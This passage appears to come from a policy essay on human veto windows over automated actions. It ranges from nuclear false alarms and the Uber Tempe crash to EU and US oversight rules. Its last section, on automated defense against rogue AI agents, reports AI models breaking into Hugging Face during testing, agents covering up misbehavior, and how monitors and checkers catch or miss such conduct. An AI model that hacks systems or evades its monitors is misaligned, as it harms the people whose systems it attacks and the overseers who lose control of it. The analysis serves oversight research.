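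They also had good reason to expect a false alarm. A surprise attack in peacetime was very unlikely, and most oddities on their screens had innocent causes. The crew of the Vincennes, in the middle of a gun battle, expected a real attack. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, warns that the American alarms might have ended worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

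### When silence launches nothing

In all four cases, a launch required someone to order it, so no missile would have flown if the people responsible had frozen, argued or failed to answer the phone. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and an execute-unless-vetoed design removes it.

Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (SIOP was the US nuclear war plan), describes a less famous alarm, reported in a call at 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979. One of three West Coast radars had indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Procedure called for the Pentagon's duty officer to bring in national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the country's top general. He considered doing so, but held off as no second radar confirmed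 the track and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

The officer's hesitation was useful because evidence came in while he waited and nothing was launched. If a computer had been set to retaliate after four minutes unless he vetoed it, the same hesitation would have started a nuclear war.

Suppose an officer facing a false alarm wrongly believes it 5% of the time, and is still undecided or out of reach at the deadline 20% of the time. Then 5% of false alarms lead to a launch if his approval is required, compared with 25% if the launch goes ahead unless he vetoes it. Requiring approval also means that a real attack gets no immediate response if the officer is undecided or out of reach. A country can accept that risk more easily if enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate later.

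The American system let some actions go ahead quickly on thin evidence. Before June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Starting engines is easy to reverse, and a bomber on the ground has only minutes to escape. But such precautions can continue after the reason for them is gone. On June 3, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

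In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could set off a retaliatory strike under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. A few officers in a bunker would then launch rockets that broadcast the launch order to the missile silos. Perimeter was not execute-unless-vetoed, because those officers still had to act, but silence from the leaders counted toward a launch.

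### How far the record supports trust in people

Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. Four correct judgments are far too few to prove this. Officers who believed one false alarm in three would judge four in a row correctly about 20% of the time.

The record is also biased by survival, which is a worse problem than its size. If someone had believed a false alarm and started a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write the case report. We therefore cannot tell from the absence of such a case whether the officers were reliable or lucky.

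Smaller mistakes don't have this problem, because everyone survives them, and there were many. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two tests, on March 5 and 6, 1980, in which simulated data again entered the warning system as real. Staff recognized both errors immediately. In the second test, everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open phone line. Eight days after the second test, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. Before that alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the US government's auditors at GAO, reports that NORAD eventually got a separate test facility.

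The count of false alarms is incomplete because, until June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false warnings that came from its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

People caught the most important errors in an organization that kept producing new ones, which is some evidence that human checks are valuable. But all four alarms were false, so someone who dismissed every warning would have done just as well. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how well the same officers would have recognized a real attack, especially since the expectation that helped them doubt these alarms would also have made them doubt a real warning.

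Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" on June 3 even after the officers had recognized the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An attacker who could insert false warnings would have a reason to do so before a real attack.

A strong bias toward disbelief is still sensible here under the earlier formula for the value of a veto, because launching by mistake is so much worse than responding late. But the history can't show how strong the bias was. Researchers could measure it in a war game by mixing simulated attacks with false alarms and counting how often trained officers dismiss each, although the officers might act differently because they know no cities are at stake.

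### AI in nuclear warning

Some planners hope AI will recognize missile launches faster, giving leaders more time to decide. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that checking the AI could use up the time it saves. A good average score in tests doesn't show whether a particular warning is right. AI can also make mistakes that no person would, and it is often hard to find out why it reached a conclusion. Since a single false alarm could be catastrophic, leaders would have to verify every warning.

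This argument is not based on measurements, and its strength depends on how the AI is designed. If AI saved two minutes and the check took three, leaders would lose a minute. But the officers in 1979 found the first inconsistencies within 60 seconds because they could compare two sources directly. An AI that flagged a launch but kept the satellite and radar displays separate might well save time. Merging everything into a single verdict would prevent the comparison that exposed the false attacks of 1979 and 1980.

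Governments have mostly made promises about the final step, the decision to launch. In 2024, the United States and China stated jointly that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Amoroso and colleagues observe that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that humans must make that decision. The same states have not ruled out using AI to process sensor data, look for launch preparations or help select a response. Of the four stages of automation, the promises reserve deciding and acting for a person, but machines may still gather and analyze the information that person relies on.

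Keating describes what can go wrong at those earlier stages. CNN reported in September 2026 that, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. That belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI. Military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war". People made every decision in that chain, and a president with sole control of nuclear launch could likewise have to decide within minutes based on a false warning from AI.

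## Who is blamed when a nominal supervisor fails, and what the law requires

A supervisor who had little chance of stopping a wrong action may still be blamed for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system.

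### Elish's cases

The first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

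In the second case, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation in control. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

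Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Any failure after that can only be the pilot's. A veto window certified in the same way would have the same flaw. If the hospital's supervisor needs 40 seconds to check the change log and the standard allows her 20, the records will show that the program worked correctly and that she responded too late.

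Elish doesn't think the human operator is blamed every time. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to look into the causes before the press reported them. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after highly publicized accidents.

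She chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots also made real mistakes, and whether they got more than their share of the blame is harder to judge.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

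| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her past positions at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held back its braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
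| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control at 39 mph | Turned the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the car was supposed to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but the system did not alert the driver until it was too late for anyone to prevent the crash.

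Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

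An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The NTSB considered that probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Between 40% and 80% of attentive safety drivers would have responded in time if they reacted like the simulator drivers in the takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues collected. A driver already watching the road with her hands near the wheel would probably do better.

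The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could interfere with Uber's own system. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

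### Who answered for it

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to a neighboring county. That county's chief prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The case then returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

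Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She had working brakes and a few seconds to use them, and she chose to stream a show. But Uber had removed or disabled most other safeguards and then relied on a person to stay alert through a monotonous job, which decades of research had shown people do badly. The criminal case dealt only with her share of the failure.

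### Experiments on blame

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, final version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether people generally judge such crashes this way. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian and rated how much each driver, human or machine, was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. In some stories the car drove and a human was supposed to step in if it made a mistake, like a supervisor with a veto.

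In the second of three studies, a fully autonomous car that hit a pedestrian received a blame score of 76. When a human supervisor also failed to react, the supervisor scored about 70 and the car's score fell to 60, even though the car had made the same mistake. People had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable doesn't explain the difference.

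When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, however, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, people blamed human and machine drivers about equally even when both had chosen wrongly.

People don't seem to blame the human less when they know that the human could hardly have coped. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that suddenly signalled its driver to take over and crashed when the driver failed to do so. Some of the drivers had been reading the news, and others had drifted into a daydream. Participants recognized that distracted drivers were less able to take over, but still held the driver far more responsible than the car or its maker. They blamed daydreamers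 about as much as readers, even though daydreaming is involuntary.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's harmful decision when the human's teammate is an AI, even when they imagine being that human. Its four studies, with about 1,800 participants, described a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending decision, without saying which member was at fault. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They saw the AI as having less autonomy, and so as less answerable.

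Other experiments found the opposite. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. Fifty participants blamed the AI more than the user, and thought the AI was much better able to foresee the result. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

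The pattern therefore doesn't hold in every case. It is strongest when a human had the job of stepping in and didn't, as when a supervisor misses a veto. The user in the hacking story had no such job.

### Where the machine's share goes

A court can't fine a program or send it to prison, so any blame jurors would give the machine has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving AI, such as an agent that deleted a company's files. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

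In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, part of its share of the blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company that had deployed it. Much of this shift occurred because everyone else's share grew in proportion. In 26 of 95 judgments, however, the user or the victim received more blame than proportional growth would explain.

In *Don't blame me*, 274 drone overseers held the AI and its developer about as responsible for a crash when software left them one possible response as when it left them six, even though having no real choice made them feel less that they had caused it. Designers who take choices away from an overseer can't assume that anyone else will feel responsible instead.

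### Doctors who overrule an AI

A supervisor also has to consider how others will judge her if she vetoes an action and harm follows. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied this with 2,000 American adults acting as jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany. In each story, a doctor consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose and accepted or rejected its advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from 1,202 Americans.

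| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, disagreeing with the AI lowered the doctor's score by about 0.4 points. The evidence from Germany was weaker. Among German doctors, and also among the German public, only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

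Even the lowest American rating was above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant didn't consider any of these doctors unreasonable. But the penalty gives a cautious professional a reason to go along with the machine. If a hospital supervisor expects the same treatment, a false veto will look worse to her than a wrong action she let through, regardless of which harms patients more. That would weaken the fitting intentions that effective oversight requires.

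### When the company pays

Juries sometimes hold the manufacturer partly liable. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

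The jury's division of fault resembles the experimental results, with the human blamed about twice as much as the maker. Tesla nevertheless owed more money than the driver, because punitive damages fell on Tesla alone. Uber's settlement and the Therac-25 lawsuits also show that civil claims reach companies. Prosecutors, however, have tended to charge only the driver. NHPR reports that California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after a car on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people, in what was believed to be the first such felony case. A nominal supervisor is thus more likely to shield a company from prosecution and public anger than from a large damages award.

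### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article mainly binds the company that builds the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

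None of these requirements sets a minimum time for a veto. A window of a few seconds could comply if the overseer can see at a glance what is wrong, or can undo the action afterward. If she needs 40 seconds to interpret an output and the system acts after 20, the maker would struggle to argue that she can oversee it effectively. No court has yet decided how strictly to read "effectively".

The law is clearer about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is an approve-to-execute requirement, so a veto window of any length would not satisfy it.

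Article 14 might not apply to the hospital's program. The Act counts safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act also doesn't apply to military systems.

### Rules for weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require that a person approve each attack, or even be able to veto it. Weapons that select and attack targets on their own normally need a special review by senior officials, realistic testing, and controls that trained operators can easily understand.

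A veto window of a few seconds can therefore comply with the directive, and may even make approval easier. The directive waives the senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massive attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode is of this general type. The directive defines such weapons as ones whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A strict reading would rule out a window too short to use. But the directive doesn't specify what share of mistaken engagements an operator must catch to meet this standard, so a developer has a reason to include a supervisor but little reason to measure how well the supervisor performs.

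There are no international rules on autonomous weapons yet, so a short veto window has no international standard to meet. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. Earlier drafts referred to "context-appropriate" human judgment and control. If that wording survives, it will leave the acceptable length of a veto window open, as the American directive does.

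### Green's objection, and a reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argues that rules like these can do harm because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. He also argues that relying on this oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors blame the human when something goes wrong.

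Green would require an agency first to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the system was used. Under that standard, a hospital couldn't list its supervisor as a safeguard until it had tested how many wrong disconnections she stops.

Strong evidence supports his first objection when the supervisor has little time or sees hundreds of harmless requests. His second fits the American directive better than Article 14. The directive can exempt a supervised weapon from a review, whereas Article 14 requires the builder to make oversight possible, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue.

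A defender of oversight rules can reply that a named human is useful even if she catches few errors. If she knows she will have to answer for a decision, she has a reason to object beforehand, both to a particular action and to the length of the veto window. The airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more. A court can also question her about what the screen showed and who designed the job.

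That reply works only if the supervisor can object without being punished for it, and if the inquiry extends beyond her conduct. In Florida, jurors heard about the driver's conduct and the company's design in the same trial, and divided the fault between the driver and the company. In Arizona, Vasquez's guilty plea ended the case before a trial, so no criminal jury heard Uber explain why its car had waited a full second for her to act and sounded no alert during that time.

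## Whether a nominal veto makes automated defense against rogue AI safer

The thief on the hospital's network might be an AI agent, either one belonging to an outside attacker or one of the hospital's own acting against the people who run it. "Rogue AI" usually means the second kind. A defensive program that detects either kind can isolate machines or revoke the agent's access within seconds unless a supervisor objects. Her veto is nominal if she has the right to object but can rarely use it well.

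Such an incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A defender's options depend on who runs the agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organization can control every agent it governs itself, but loses that control when other people's agents are involved. The hospital can switch off its own agent, but against an outsider's agent it can only close off its own machines.

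### How fast attackers and defenders move

The security company CrowdStrike tracks "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the average fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report to 29 minutes in its 2026 report. It also gives timings for several attacks by AI agents, including one on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's timings for an incident with one of its own agents.

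| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| An average criminal intruder reaches a second machine | 29 minutes |
| The fastest recorded intruder reaches a second machine | 27 seconds |
| An AI agent in an Argentine healthcare network changes tactics after a block | 29 seconds |
| An AI agent completes an attack on an Amazon decoy | 12 minutes 42 seconds |
| The Dutch institute detects an attack run by AI agents | 19 minutes |
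| The institute mounts its first response | 19 hours |
| OpenAI's monitoring system flags its own agent | Within 15 minutes |
| A person begins to review the flag | 3 more minutes |
| OpenAI stops the agent | Another 2.5 hours |

In both defensive cases, people took hours to act. Even with a veto window, a program that isolated the agent 20 seconds after detecting it would have saved nearly all of that time. The comparison may make automation look better than it is, because the Dutch institute relies on volunteers who had to assemble in person, and OpenAI's staff may have had reasons to let their agent continue. CrowdStrike also sells protection against fast attacks, so it benefits when such attacks look alarming.

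Some defensive tasks are less urgent. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes approve-to-execute tools that find a flaw in software, propose a patch and send it to a person for review. The piece warns that this review can be too slow to beat an attacker's AI. But Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that the fastest attack on a flaw with publicly available attack code took 35 minutes. There is therefore usually time for a ten-minute review of a patch, though there may not be before isolating a machine.

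None of these figures measures how often security staff overrule an automatic isolation, or how often they are right to do so. Columbus suggests that companies at least measure how quickly they can shut down their own agents.

### Errors that a veto can and can't correct

A veto can stop a mistaken isolation but can't start one the program failed to propose. The Dutch institute's attackers worked for 19 minutes before anyone detected them, and a veto would not have shortened that time. To respond to a missed attack, a supervisor needs her own evidence and a button that starts the isolation.

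A veto window also delays correct isolations if the program waits for the window to close before acting. CrowdStrike estimates that an AI agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. At that rate, the agent could issue about eight more commands during a 20-second window.

The hospital could avoid the delay by having the program isolate the machine immediately and letting the supervisor reconnect it. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale, with an added option to undo the action. It works for isolating a server, which the supervisor can reverse with one click, but not for wiping the server's disk.

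### A worked example

Suppose a company's program isolates 1,000 machines over several years, 900 because of real attacks and 100 by mistake. A mistaken isolation costs $20,000 in lost work, and a real attack that continues costs $500,000. With a 20-second window, the supervisor from the earlier examples stops 59 of the mistaken isolations and, at a false-veto rate of 1%, nine of the correct ones. By the value-of-veto formula, her vetoes save the company $1.2 million and cost it $4.5 million.

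The formula does not account for harm during the wait. If intruders reach their next machine at random moments, after 29 minutes on average, about 1.1% of them will do so in any given 20 seconds. That is about ten of the 900 attacks, which would cost another $5 million if each did as much damage as an attack the supervisor lets through.

The table adds two alternatives. In the first, a nominal supervisor catches about 14% of wrong isolations, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and mistakenly stops two correct ones. In the second, the system isolates every machine immediately. A reviewer who has time to check the records then reconnects 95 of the 100 wrongly isolated machines, early enough to avoid 90% of the cost, but also reconnects two that are under attack.

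| Design | Saved by correcting mistakes | Lost to mistaken vetoes or reconnections | Lost to waiting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second veto, attentive supervisor | $1.2 million | $4.5 million | $5.0 million | −$8.3 million |
| 20-second veto, nominal supervisor | $0.3 million | $1.0 million | $5.0 million | −$5.7 million |
| Immediate isolation, review afterward | $1.7 million | $1.0 million | None | +$0.7 million |

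The nominal supervisor does less harm than the attentive one because she rarely presses the veto button. Even a perfect supervisor, who stopped all 100 mistaken isolations and none of the correct ones, would save $2 million, less than half of what the wait costs. If intruders took 27 seconds on average to reach another machine, as the fastest one did, about half of them would do so during the window.

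These results depend on the assumption that a missed attack costs 25 times as much as a mistaken isolation. In the earlier armed drone example, a wrong action was catastrophic, while a false veto was a nuisance. In defense against a rogue AI, wrongly blocking an action is often worse than wrongly taking one, so a veto is harder to justify. It becomes worthwhile if the defensive action is very destructive. With the other numbers unchanged, a mistaken isolation would have to cost more than about $160,000 to justify the attentive supervisor's veto, and more than about $430,000 to justify the nominal supervisor's.

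### Arguments for keeping a weak veto

A supervisor who misses most mistakes might still stop a gross one, such as the program isolating every machine in the hospital after a faulty update. The Cipher Brief's piece argues for faster automated defense but concedes that reviewers catch obvious errors that AI is bad at recognizing. Anthropic's testers did approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, but each command was one line of text among dozens of similar prompts, and a whole hospital going offline is harder to overlook. The officers who recognized that the 1979 missile attack warning was false also caught a gross error, though they had minutes and a second set of sensors.

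The hospital could guard against this particular mistake more reliably with a fixed limit, such as isolating at most five machines an hour without approval. The limit would slow the hospital's response to a large attack, but it would work even when the supervisor was away from her desk.

People can also catch some problems that a machine misses. This helps more against a rogue AI than against an ordinary fault, because the defensive program may be built on a model similar to the one that has gone wrong. However, Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands as Claude Code's checker, so the advantage may be small.

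A supervisor who sees only the program's own display will share even more of its errors. Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display an agent's behavior as critical to security. Doing so would help any human reviewer, but it takes engineering work beyond adding a veto button.

Another argument for a veto window is that it keeps people informed, so they can take over if the automation fails. The MIT drone experiment gave this only weak support. In any case, the supervisor learns just as much from an alert that a machine has already been isolated, so her need for information doesn't justify delaying the isolation.

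Legitimacy is harder to test. Employees may tolerate a program that can cut them off from their work if they know a colleague can stop it, and airline pilots preferred approve-to-execute mainly because it kept them in control. However, The Cipher Brief's piece argues that a nominal reviewer mostly gives an organization someone to name as accountable afterward, and that responsibility belongs more with the people who decided what the system may do. If employees learned after an incident that the veto had never worked, they would probably trust the program less than if the company had called it automatic from the start.

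### Arguments against it

The strongest objection based on measurement is that a weak veto catches very few additional mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, adding people to the checker would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. The testers were judging an agent's commands rather than mistaken isolations, but a 20-second deadline probably wouldn't have improved their results.

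A nominal veto can also create false assurance. The Cipher Brief's piece cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", which ProPublica reported on in 2025. Pentagon rules restricted foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft hired people in the United States to enter code changes for engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were entering. The arrangement was meant to satisfy the rule, but it offered little protection against a harmful change.

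This is one case, and it involved no AI, but it shows that an organization can meet a requirement for human review without getting much of a review. False assurance does the most damage when it leads a company to drop other safeguards, as when Uber cut its test crews from two people to one. A company that described its veto as nominal would avoid most of this problem, but then it could hardly count the veto as a safeguard.

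The risk of mistaken vetoes is probably highest during a real attack. Perhaps half of all isolations are mistakes in a quiet month, while during an attack it might be one in a hundred. By the earlier formula for the decision criterion, the supervisor should then require 99 times stronger evidence to veto than in the quiet month. But months of harmless alerts have taught her to expect mistakes, and she may not realize that conditions have changed until several machines are under attack.

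There is little direct evidence of how often people veto correct automated actions. Patriot crews vetoed none of their nine engagements with real missiles in 2003, but they were at war and had been trained to trust the system. The American officers who dismissed the false nuclear alarms never faced a real attack. A company could measure this by staging a realistic attack on an ordinary night and counting how many correct isolations its staff stopped.

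Overload limits the damage from mistaken vetoes because a supervisor can't veto alerts she never reaches, but it also keeps her from correcting them. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents interact.

### Human judgment before and after the attack

The same people can do more good before an attack, when they have longer to think. They can decide how much evidence the program needs before it isolates a machine, which machines it must never touch, and how many it may isolate without approval. They can also test each threshold on records of past incidents and count the errors, while a supervisor with 20 seconds to decide has no time to test her judgment that way.

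Thresholds fail when conditions change. CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it within 60 minutes. As breakout times fell, the company concluded that the rule was "kind of dead", as its senior vice president Adam Meyers put it. A hospital that sets thresholds this year therefore has to revisit them, and it needs someone on call for attacks its planners didn't imagine.

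Another option is to lengthen the veto window for actions with more serious consequences. A group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, convened in Singapore in May 2026, agreed that people can't approve every step of an agent's work. The group recommended requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The Cipher Brief's piece likewise objects to treating automatic patching of an isolated system the same as a lethal strike.

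The Singapore group also described responses that increase in severity, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and shutting it down permanently. The early steps make the later decisions less urgent. Once the hospital's program has cut an agent off from patient records, the supervisor can take ten minutes to decide whether to shut down the whole server, because the agent can do much less harm in the meantime. The group recommended building the stopping mechanism outside the agent, where the agent can't tamper with it, and making the agent's actions reversible.

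A second automatic checker is much faster than a person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI to monitor another as typical. But a checker that can veto isolations also makes costly mistakes. Suppose it performed as well as Claude Code's checker did in Anthropic's own tests, stopping 89% of wrong actions and 0.4% of right ones. In the worked example, it would save the company about $1.8 million and cost it about the same amount.

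A second checker would be more useful as another detector, with the company isolating a machine if either program detected an attack. This would catch some of the attacks that the first program misses, which no veto can do. It would also cause more mistaken isolations, but the benefit of stopping one additional attack would outweigh the harm of up to 25 of them. The benefit would be smaller if the two programs used similar models and so missed the same attacks.

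Review after the event is the slowest option and in many cases the most accurate. It did best in the worked example because the reviewer could check the records while the machine was already isolated. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside audits before release and monitoring during use. Investigators can use what they learn to correct the thresholds. Review doesn't help if the harm is irreversible, and it depends on records that the agent can't alter. Rein notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence because current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding their misbehavior.

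### What is known about monitoring at AI companies

AI companies would probably be the first to face a rogue agent, since they use their newest models internally before anyone else can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's monitoring of internal use into checks after the fact and measures that block an action. The blocking measures include reviews of code changes, which are a form of approve-to-execute, as well as sandboxes and automatic classifiers, which work without a human decision.

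The report describes catastrophic harm from misalignment (goals that conflict with the developer's intentions) as "likely to be mitigated" if Anthropic knows about the misalignment or if it appears only in certain contexts. It expresses less confidence in mitigation when the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based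 on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review covers only one company. METR's earlier pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

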